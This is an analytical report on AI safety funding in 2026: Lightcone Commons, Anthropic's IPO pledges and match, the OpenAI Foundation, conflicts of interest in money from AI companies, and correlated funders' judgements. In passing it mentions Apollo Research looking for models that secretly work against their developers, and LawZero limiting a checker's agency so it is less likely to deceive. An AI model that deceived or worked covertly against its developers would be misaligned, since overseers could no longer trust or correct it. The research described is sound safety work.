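Donors and evaluators on Lightcone Commons can't block a grant that someone else wants to make. Habryka expects many of them to disagree strongly but thinks they can still share the cost of projects they all like. If a donor on the platform had wanted to support Wentworth after the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew his grant, nobody could have stopped them. An evaluator who thinks a project is dangerous can only try to persuade its donors not to fund it. Habryka may refuse to send a grant through the platform's own charity or company, but the donor can then pay the grantee directly.

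Donors can also give budgets to direct grantors, who make grants on their own between rounds. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. The grantor loses money only if the round awards the project less than that. Projects get quick decisions, and grantors can take more risks because they expect to recover much of what they spend. A grantor with good judgement can use the same budget many times.

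*My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, by someone a private donor brought onto the platform, suggests how differently such people may choose. Its author is reluctant to fund general efforts to bring more people into the field, especially those that end up mainly supplying staff to AI companies, whereas Coefficient has spent heavily on training programmes.

### The first round

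In July Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. His provisional list included about $15 million from Tallinn and Moskovitz and at least $5 million from two anonymous donors. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which share some managers, promised about $2 million each, and two individuals promised about $300,000 in all. These pledges come to roughly $24 million.

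By November, Lightcone Commons expected to distribute about $45 million. It no longer listed the anonymous donors or the amounts from Tallinn and Moskovitz, so the source of the other $21 million is unclear. If the money came from new donors, Lightcone Commons has done more than any other fund this year to attract them. If Tallinn or Moskovitz gave more, it has mainly given existing donors another set of evaluators.

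Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and Habryka had planned to announce recommendations around 22 October. By 1 November Lightcone Commons had not published a total or a list of grantees, although the donors seem to have made their decisions. Manifold Markets announced that day that the donors had collectively granted it $275,000, which is 0.6 per cent of the expected total and too little to show which research agendas the evaluators favoured.

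Evaluators' recommendations for the second round are due on 1 December, and the round is due to close in mid-December. Habryka originally planned a round every three months and now aims for one a month. In September he hoped to reach that pace in early 2027, with an average wait of two to three weeks. Evaluators, most of whom have other jobs, would then have to assess new applications every month, and Habryka estimates that each round takes them at least 20 to 30 hours.

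## How much money could Anthropic's founders and staff give, and when?

Lightcone Commons expects to give away about $45 million in its first round. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away shares worth about 2,500 times as much, and about half of its employees have also made pledges. They still own most of these shares, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety research.

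Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff and others have a right to receive. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 the next day and had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November. Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.35 billion, which is more than Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in 2026.

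### What the founders and staff have promised

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owned about 1.8 per cent of Anthropic. At the $380 billion valuation of February 2026, the pledges came to $37.8 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* At the $965 billion valuation of May, the same percentages would make the pledges worth about $97 billion.

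That second sum leaves out dilution, in which a company issues new shares and each old one becomes a smaller part of the whole. At the $83 price, the Associated Press valued the pledges at $112 billion, which implies that each founder owns about 1.3 per cent of the company, not 1.8. Anthropic has issued shares to investors and staff since February, which explains part of the gap, and Forbes may also have guessed too high. Even so, each founder's stake is now worth about $20 billion, roughly what Moskovitz and Good Ventures have together.

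Employees can also pledge shares, and Anthropic matches their donations with shares of its own. Canelakes reported, from plan documents that Anthropic filed before the share sale, that the company gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each donated by newer staff. The lower rate applies to people whose job offers date from 17 May 2024 or later, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. A $1 million gift of shares therefore brings charities $4 million if the donor is a longer-serving employee and $2 million if the donor is a newer one.

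TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, staff had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which Anthropic would match with another $53 billion. The match is 2.3 times the pledges, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares must qualify for the three-to-one rate. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. If that figure excludes the founders, staff have pledged about a tenth of what they own. If it includes the founders' $140 billion, staff have pledged about a quarter of the rest.

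Anthropic has also put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. The table values everything at $83 a share.

| Promise | Value, $ billion | Who controls the shares now | Can they change their minds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80 per cent | 112 | The founders | Yes |
| Staff pledges | About 20 | The staff, until they donate | Apparently, until they donate |
| Anthropic's match | About 46 | Anthropic | It owes the match only on shares that staff donate |
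| Public Benefit Fund | 70 | Anthropic | It owns the fund and chooses what to support |

These four rows add up to about 18 per cent of the company's shares. That fits Anthropic's claim that it has dedicated roughly 20 per cent to the "public good", as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

### Which promises are binding

The founders' pledges are the largest but the least binding. In the registration document for its share sale, Anthropic called them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. Staff pledges also depend on whether people follow through, as UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* points out.

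A gift of shares becomes final when a charity receives them, including a charity that runs donor-advised funds. An employee who has moved shares into such a fund can't take them back, but can wait years before recommending a grant because the law sets no minimum payout. The shares will eventually go to charity, but the employee can pick a cause other than AI safety.

Founders often keep their shares to keep their votes, but Anthropic's seven founders have less reason to. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they jointly own holds one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. The founders could give away their ordinary shares without losing those votes.

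### How much might reach AI safety each year

If the founders paid out 5 per cent of their pledge each year and a quarter of that went to AI safety, it would receive about $0.5 billion a year at the February valuation, $1.2 billion at the May valuation and $1.4 billion at the $83 share price.

Both rates are assumptions. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, so that rate is a natural starting point. Even with a large professional staff, Moskovitz and Tuna gave away just under 4 per cent of their fortune through Coefficient in 2025. Donors who expect AI to transform society within a few years might spend much faster.

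The share that will go to AI safety is harder to guess. Coefficient put about 40 per cent of its 2025 giving into AI safety. Anthropic's founders worry about AI risk too, but they have other concerns. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei discussed the pledge in a January letter warning that extreme concentration of wealth could "break society". That suggests he may give a good deal to reduce inequality. Staff may send large sums to global health charities through GiveWell, or spend on political campaigns. But TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that the money would go mainly to AI safety research and organisations associated with effective altruism.

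The next table shows how the yearly sum changes with both rates, at $112 billion.

| Paid out each year | 10% to AI safety | 25% to AI safety | 50% to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 5% | $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 10% | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $5.6 billion |

The highest figure is 25 times the lowest, so the middle one shouldn't be given much weight. All nine figures also depend on the founders giving everything they pledged and on the share price holding. If the founders give only half, every figure halves.

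Staff pledges and Anthropic's match add about $66 billion. If 5 per cent of that were given each year and a quarter of the giving went to AI safety, they would supply $0.8 billion a year. With the founders' share, the total would be about $2.2 billion a year, compared with the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects from the whole field in 2026. The Public Benefit Fund could add more, but Anthropic will choose what it pays for and has its own interests in which research gets done.

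AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports a much larger figure from Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In May, she estimated that the value of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy across all causes. At a 5 per cent payout, Anthropic's founders and staff would supply about $9 billion of that.

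### When they can sell or give

Before the listing, staff could turn shares into cash only when Anthropic arranged a tender offer, in which outside investors buy shares from employees. In February 2026 it offered to let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. The sale took place in April at $25.91 a share, and Protos reported that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, were among the sellers. Transformer reported that would-be buyers struggled to find employees willing to sell.

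A share worth $25.91 in April was worth $87.64 on 23 November, so a donor who held on until then could give 3.4 times as much. Waiting was less helpful to research groups that could have used the money in the summer, and nobody in April could have known that the price would rise.

The listing lets staff sell their shares on a public market, but a lock-up agreement stops most holders from selling or giving away the bulk of their shares for several months. The dates below come from the timetable in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* and reports in Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* and Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

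| Date | Who can sell more shares |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Staff, up to 10% of their shares |
| From 15 December 2026 | Holders of less than 0.5% of the company, up to 303 million shares that month |
| After Anthropic's first quarterly results | Staff, another 35% |
| 17 May 2027 at the latest | Most other holders; founders, up to 29% of their shares |
| 18 November 2027 at the latest | Founders, the rest |

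After the early windows, most employees must also set the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. A forum post, *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, predicted that money would reach donor-advised funds around the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest. That is a reasonable guess for most of the money. A research group hoping for a large grant from an employee's account should probably plan for late 2027, since the employee still has to choose where the money goes.

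The founders could give sooner than their lock-up suggests. Each planned to sell about 3.3 million shares in the public offering, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian news report. At $83 a share, that is about $270 million each, or $1.9 billion for all seven before tax. If they gave away 80 per cent of that now, they would give $1.5 billion. From May they could transfer 29 per cent of their holdings, worth about $41 billion at the same price.

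### Why tax favours early gifts, and why grants may still come slowly

American tax law rewards people who give in the same year as a windfall. An employee who receives shares as pay owes income tax on their value. Someone who donates shares held for more than a year can deduct their market value, up to 30 per cent of that year's income, and owes no tax on the rise in price. For example, an employee with $10 million of income in 2027, all taxed as pay, who gives $3 million of older shares to a donor-advised fund would save about $1 million in federal income tax. If the same person made that gift in a later year with an income of $500,000, they could deduct only $150,000 that year and would have to spread the rest over the next five years.

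This gives staff a reason to put shares into donor-advised funds in 2026 and 2027, but no reason to make grants from them. Staff get the full tax benefit when the shares enter the account, even if the money isn't granted until five years later.

Newly rich people have usually been slow to give. David Callahan, the founder of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that many very rich people give little early on because they are busy and need time to work out what to do with the money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Moskovitz and Tuna started young, but Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, some of it from other donors, and that is well under half of what the couple have left.

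Anthropic's staff may give sooner than Moskovitz and Tuna did. Many have thought about giving for years, and the match rewards those who give. Advisers such as Longview and Coefficient already have lists of projects, which Moskovitz and Tuna didn't have in 2011. According to *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, most staff would rather find a fund manager they trust than judge charities themselves. Much of the delay could therefore depend on how quickly they choose one. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, which runs donor-advised funds for Anthropic employees, expects younger donors to give faster, though his company gains if they do.

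### What they have given so far

Anthropic's accounts are the clearest evidence of actual giving. In the third quarter of 2026, the company recorded a $2 billion expense to match shares that staff had donated in August. It paid the match in October with about 28 million non-voting shares, Protos reported, or about $71 a share. Staff gave about $0.7 billion if the company matched every donation three to one, or $2 billion if it matched every donation one to one. The gifts and the match together were therefore worth between $2.7 billion and $4 billion.

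That is more than the whole AI safety field expects to receive from philanthropists in 2026. None of it appears in Manifund's table, because money given to a donor-advised fund doesn't reach researchers until the donor recommends a grant. No public list seems to show which charities received the August shares, how much went into donor-advised funds, or how much, if any, has reached AI safety groups.

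Weinberg points out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the match is expensive for Anthropic's other shareholders. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to Gulf News. Without the $2 billion match, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September, so those pledges look fairly safe. Later recruits may get worse terms, as people hired after May 2024 already have.

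Anthropic has made some gifts as a company, though most have little to do with AI safety research. It has committed $200 million to study and address the effects of AI on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. The first $500,000 of the San Francisco money went to four local groups, including a food bank and a winter shelter. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

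The founders have pledged billions, but that money has not yet funded a large public grant for AI safety. At least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, the American government's savings scheme for children, AsiaOne reported after the Treasury secretary mentioned the plan on television.

### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety groups have relied on one donor's fortune before. The Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX launched in February 2022, hoped to give away at least $100 million that year. People left their jobs to start projects with its grants. FTX went bankrupt in November after customers learned it couldn't return their deposits, and the fund's staff resigned. Groups that were counting on promised grants never received the money.

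Some recipients of FTX money had to return it. FTX had funded its philanthropy partly with customers' money, so the people handling its bankruptcy could reclaim grants on the customers' behalf. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

Anthropic's shares are different because the company sells a real product and its employees earned the shares as pay. Jeff Kaufman, who leads a detection project at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned shares even if the AI industry collapsed. He is right about completed gifts, so a researcher who has spent a grant from an Anthropic employee has little reason to fear having to repay it.

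AI safety groups could still lose money they were counting on, as they did when FTX collapsed. A group that hires ten people because it expects a founder's gift in 2028 has no more legal claim to the money than the Future Fund's disappointed applicants had. A pledge can also shrink without fraud if the company's share price falls. Eight of the ten largest American listings of 2026 were trading below their offer price on 18 November, with an average loss of 23 per cent, according to Gulf News. A fall of that size would cut the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $86 billion. That would still be an enormous sum, so a moderate fall matters less to AI safety than whether the founders give at all.

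A severe fall in AI shares would matter more, because it would hit several funders at once. The OpenAI Foundation depends on its stake in OpenAI, and Macroscopic and Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. But AsiaOne reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025. A laboratory that replaced half of its Coefficient grant with money from Anthropic staff would have more donors to turn to if one disliked its work, but it would have much less protection against a crash than the number of donors suggests.

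## Can money from AI companies pay for research the companies would not choose?

A funder that depends on AI shares can lose money because of the research it supports, as well as in a crash. An evaluator might report that a new model isn't safe to release, or a campaign might persuade lawmakers to slow the industry down, and either could lower the value of the shares. How much this affects the choice of grants depends on who chooses and what they have at stake.

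| Source of the money | Who chooses the grants | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own grants | Company staff | Sales, release dates, their standing with their employer |
| A foundation that owns company shares | The foundation's board and staff | Most of the foundation's assets |
| Employees' personal gifts | The employee, often with an adviser | The value of unsold shares, good relations at work |
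| Early investors' gains | The investor, or a foundation the investor supports | The value of any shares they still hold |

Companies keep the most control when they make the grants themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI chose 14 research and pilot projects from more than 400 proposals, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). The projects share $1 million, about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in credit for using OpenAI's models. They follow up a policy paper that OpenAI published in June, and some deal with AI safety. The Korean project will use AI to study how well the country's parliament holds the government to account. That research may be useful, but it is hard to think of a result that would harm OpenAI's interests.

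### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation still controls the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the OpenAI Foundation's tax filing. The Foundation has more assets than any other American charity. At the end of 2025 it held OpenAI shares worth about $140.2 billion, roughly 26 per cent of the company, and rights to more shares worth $26.8 billion. It had started that year with about $14 million.

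A 1 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would cost the OpenAI Foundation about $1.7 billion, nearly 13 times the $130 million of AI resilience grants it was finalising in June 2026. Its staff could worry about this for unselfish reasons, because the same shares fund its work on Alzheimer's disease and everything else it does. A grant that helped to delay an OpenAI model could lower the value of those shares and leave less money for curing diseases.

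The Foundation's leaders also have close ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor chairs the Foundation's board and, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), OpenAI's board too. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the AI resilience programme, was one of a handful of OpenAI co-founders still working for the company when the Foundation hired him in March, according to Fortune (2026). The head of the Foundation's work with nonprofits was an OpenAI vice-president. But the Foundation has also hired experienced grantmakers from elsewhere, including Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million of science and health grants at Coefficient Giving.

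These ties could make the Foundation's grants more useful. If an evaluator it supports found a serious fault in an OpenAI model, the Foundation could make the company act, which no other funder in the field can do. But its board would be judging evidence against a company it is responsible for, and might be slow to support an evaluator likely to find such evidence.

### What the resilience programme covers

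Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides the programme into four parts. The first three aim to prevent engineered pandemics, protect computer systems whose owners can't afford good security, and study how AI affects young people. The fourth, AI model safety, is about whether models are truthful and do what people intend. Zaremba wants it to support independent institutions that evaluate models, public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy them safely, and alignment research. The Foundation expects to put $25 billion into AI resilience and life sciences in the years ahead, but he didn't say how it would divide the money or how long it would take to spend it.

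Independent evaluators can publish results that embarrass OpenAI, so the programme could pay for work the company wouldn't choose. But the programme doesn't mention slowing AI development. Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which caused fires and deaths until societies introduced insulated wires, safety codes and testing bodies. Some cities debated abandoning electricity, and Zaremba presents making it safer as the better answer. A programme that starts from this comparison would probably offer little support to people who think AI companies should stop building more powerful systems.

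Manifund noted that by 1 November the Foundation still hadn't named the recipients of the $130 million for resilience. It has published details of other grants in the meantime. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Two weeks later, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named 163 community nonprofits that will share $50 million. The Foundation also started a $50 million programme with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI. The delay in naming the resilience recipients may have an ordinary cause, such as unsigned contracts, but until the list appears, outsiders can't tell how much went to model safety or whether any of it went to OpenAI's critics.

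The Foundation's total giving has grown quickly. It gave $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* (2026), and about $41 million in 2025. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, expected it to invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The $1 billion in grants equals 0.6 per cent of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. The 5 per cent payout rule for private foundations doesn't apply, because the Foundation isn't legally one. Five per cent would be $8.4 billion, more than four times what Manifund expects the whole AI safety field to receive in 2026.

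Manifund estimates that the Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety this year. That is probably too high if AI safety is defined narrowly, because the estimate is based on the whole resilience programme. The actual split between the programme's four parts is unknown, but if they received equal shares and only model safety counted, the figure would be about $63 million. Coefficient's share of the field's 2026 funding would then be 60 per cent instead of 54. Manifund could find only three people publicly named as working on resilience, and researchers have no way to apply to the Foundation for AI safety money.

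### Company money that others give out

Companies can also let someone else choose the grants. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million in the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, whose other backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia as well as companies and philanthropic funds.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the Institute chose the first grants. The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability, and invited 101 applicants to write full proposals. Its staff helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals, and 60 received grants. The Institute mentions no role for the companies at any stage.

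At least one award went to research that an AI company probably wouldn't choose. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to make it less likely to deceive people or pursue hidden aims. Companies such as OpenAI are working in nearly the opposite direction, building agents that act on their own.

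The award may not have depended on OpenAI's money. The Project had more than £15 million before OpenAI joined, and without OpenAI it would still have about £21 million. OpenAI's contribution probably affected how many projects won awards more than which ones did. The other funding also gives the Institute some protection, because it could carry on if OpenAI left.

The companies knew what the Project was for when they joined. Alignment research can make their products more reliable, so they may benefit no matter who wins the grants. Political campaigns and research on how to restrict AI companies are outside the Project's scope. An independent panel can therefore choose freely among projects, but only within a subject that companies are happy to support.

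When the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry association, started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, it chose an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, to administer it. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, so grantees no longer have the protection of an outside administrator. According to Manifund, the Forum will spend what is left on narrow projects aimed at urgent problems.

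OpenAI and Anthropic have made a similar arrangement for mathematics. They and the Simons Foundation, which supports basic science, committed $15 million in funding and resources, including $5 million from OpenAI, to help mathematicians understand results produced by AI, according to Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report. The Simons Foundation will distribute the funding, partly through an open call. Because it has its own money, it risks less by displeasing the companies than a small administrator would.

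These sums are modest. OpenAI gave £5.6 million (about $7 million), while its Foundation, which chooses its own grants, was finalising about 18 times as much for AI resilience alone.

### Who refuses the money

Some organisations in the field won't take AI companies' money, and others have no public rule. Transformer asked several of them in early 2026.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Money from the companies' staff |
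|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Refuses executives and people it works with on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher | Refuses companies that develop or deploy the most advanced AI | Refuses for now |
| Astralis | Refuses major companies | Refuses their employees |
| Epoch AI | Accepts | Not stated |
| FAR.AI | Has received support from the companies' AI Safety Fund | No published rule |
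| Center for AI Safety; Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Not stated | No published rule |

METR told Transformer that it usually applies tighter limits than its written rule and has declined donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". The written rule still leaves some cases open, such as a donation from an ordinary engineer at Anthropic, who is neither an executive nor, usually, someone METR works with on risk decisions. The OpenAI Foundation, which wants to support independent evaluators, controls OpenAI but is legally separate from it, so METR would have to decide whether a grant from the Foundation counted as money from OpenAI.

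Astralis goes further and refuses money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy. It therefore gives up any share of the roughly $130 billion that Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged. It has still grown so far, but a small laboratory with one main funder might find the same rule much harder to afford.

An organisation without a published rule may still turn down gifts that worry it. But outsiders can't check whether it does, and the organisation has to decide each case while someone is offering it money. FAR.AI has an extra reason to be clear about which gifts it accepts, because it also advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund on other people's grants.

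Anthropic's safety policy could leave outside reviewers dependent on donations from its employees. The February 2026 version recommends that major AI companies commission outside reviews of their safety claims, and requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, wrote that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do those reviews. A reviewer that owned no Anthropic shares could meet the requirement and still get most of its income from Anthropic employees. If those employees disliked a review, they could give elsewhere the following year.

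An evaluator that refuses donations also still needs access to the models. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models could work secretly against their developers.

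*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give them the same access as employees.

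These terms are better than a plain confidentiality agreement, because readers will learn when something is missing. But under them OpenAI still controls what METR can see, so refusing company money solves only part of METR's problem.

### Investors who fund safety research

Some of the field's older funders also made money from AI companies. If Moskovitz and Tuna gave their Anthropic stake outright to the undisclosed nonprofit that received it, they can no longer sell the shares for their own benefit. But the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Grantees also can't tell whether it is funding them as long as it remains unnamed.

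On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a stricter rule for new investments. When it or Good Ventures invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, the shares and any profit from them go by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Coefficient said it wanted its AI policy grants to be independent of any financial interest in the companies those policies would affect.

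The Against Malaria Foundation could gain a lot from this. It described a grant in August 2026 as its largest ever from Coefficient, and reported that Coefficient expected these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

This is a good rule, because Coefficient gives up the profit instead of just disclosing it. It applies by default, so exceptions are possible. It covers companies in which Coefficient and Good Ventures invest, so it doesn't cover Moskovitz's earlier purchase of Anthropic shares. Coefficient's staff may also favour a company because they chose it and believe in its work, and giving away the shares won't change that.

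Macroscopic also invested early in Anthropic, and if it still holds those shares, its budget for AI safety grants depends partly on Anthropic's success. The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem on a much larger scale. It couldn't follow Coefficient's rule without giving away the shares that pay for all its work, though it could sell some each year and invest the proceeds elsewhere.

### Employees' own gifts

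An employer can't choose where its staff donate. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (October 2026) described a $25 million gift by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules it thinks would unduly delay AI. OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules at the time, and the company stressed that the gift was personal. The New York Times reported in September that the couple had backed out of giving another $25 million.

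Anthropic employees have given to the other side. Transformer counted $401,250 from them to four candidates, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, state lawmakers whom AI safety advocates were supporting. The Brockmans' single gift was about 62 times as large. These cases don't involve research grants, but they suggest that insiders' personal giving follows their own views, and that one very rich insider can outweigh many ordinary employees.

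Founders have more at stake and more power than other employees. Anthropic's founders keep their majority of shareholder votes, although a separate trust can elect most of the directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. A founder who thinks Anthropic is moving too fast can raise it with the people who run the company, and so may see less need than other employees to pay an outside group to argue the point.

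### Would they support a campaign for a pause?

Critics expect donors with AI wealth to prefer safety work that lets the companies keep developing AI. Evaluations can reassure customers and regulators, and practical governance proposals give companies rules they can accept. A pause would stop them from releasing the products their share prices depend on. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that industry donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer wrote that PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI were unlikely to get much of the Anthropic money, and that groups whose evaluations feed into Anthropic's safety policy were well placed.

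Some evidence suggests that funders with ties to AI companies avoid work that would slow the companies down. Karnofsky has argued for getting companies to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". The OpenAI Foundation's model safety aims, as Taylor and Zaremba described them, include testing, standards and alignment research, but no work on limiting development. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

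Elmore's accusation is the weakest of the three. Coefficient may think that her campaign won't work, and Good Ventures turns down policy groups for other reasons too. Some evidence also weighs against the accusation, since Anthropic has given money to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and its employees have supported candidates who want more regulation, which could reduce the company's profits. These donors are clearly willing to accept some limits on their industry. But a company can tolerate safety rules, especially if its competitors have to follow them too, and a pause would cost it far more.

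If Anthropic staff give little to pause campaigns, it is hard to tell whether their shares or their beliefs are the reason. People who think nobody should be building more powerful AI rarely apply for jobs at Anthropic, so its staff would probably give little to these campaigns even if they owned no shares. If the shares were the main reason, employees should become more willing to support a pause after selling them. Researchers could in principle test this once the lock-up on most staff shares ends in 2027, by comparing employees who sell with those who don't. But much of the giving will go through donor-advised funds, which don't have to reveal whose account paid for a grant.

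Selling shares, or giving them to a malaria charity, deals with a financial motive but does not change a shared belief that careful companies should stay at the front of the AI race. A pause campaign would need a funder who disagrees with that belief, and the most likely one is still Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" if AI company employees used their money to improve their own industry, because they work on its problems every day and know them better than anyone. He is less confident about donors who pick causes they have never worked on. But he also warned that people who pay others to hold them accountable will find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry faces the same rules.

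His argument is strongest for technical research. When the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger backed Timaeus with Manifund money, he could use his knowledge of the field without spending his own Anthropic wealth. This is one way to get an insider's expertise with less conflict of interest. An employee who studies how models work can often tell whether an outside laboratory's experiment is worth $100,000, but has no special knowledge of whether Congress should limit AI development, and would have much more to lose if it did.

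## Do more funders mean more independent judgement?

An Anthropic employee who funds a laboratory because of something they learned at work adds both money and an independent judgement to the field. An employee who funds a grant on Coefficient's list adds only money, because Coefficient's staff have already judged the project. Both count as new donors, so the number of donors overstates the number of independent judgements.

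### What ten similar judges are worth

A grantmaker who estimates how much good a project would do will be too high or too low by some amount. Two grantmakers' errors may be unrelated, or they may tend to fall on the same projects in the same direction. The correlation, r, measures this. It is 0 if one person's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both always make the same mistake. If every pair among n grantmakers has the same correlation, together they are worth

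n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent grantmakers. Ten funders at r = 0.5 are therefore worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8.

The formula gives the number of independent judgements, m, whose average is as precise as the average of n correlated ones. If each judgement's error has variance v (a measure of spread), the average of n errors with pairwise correlation r has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n, and the average of m independent errors has variance v / m. The formula comes from setting these equal and solving for m. As n grows, m approaches 1 / r, so at r = 0.5 the average judgement of even a thousand funders is no more precise than that of two independent funders.

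| Number of funders | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 13, as in Manifund's 2026 list | 5.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that each added source can be worth much less than the one before.

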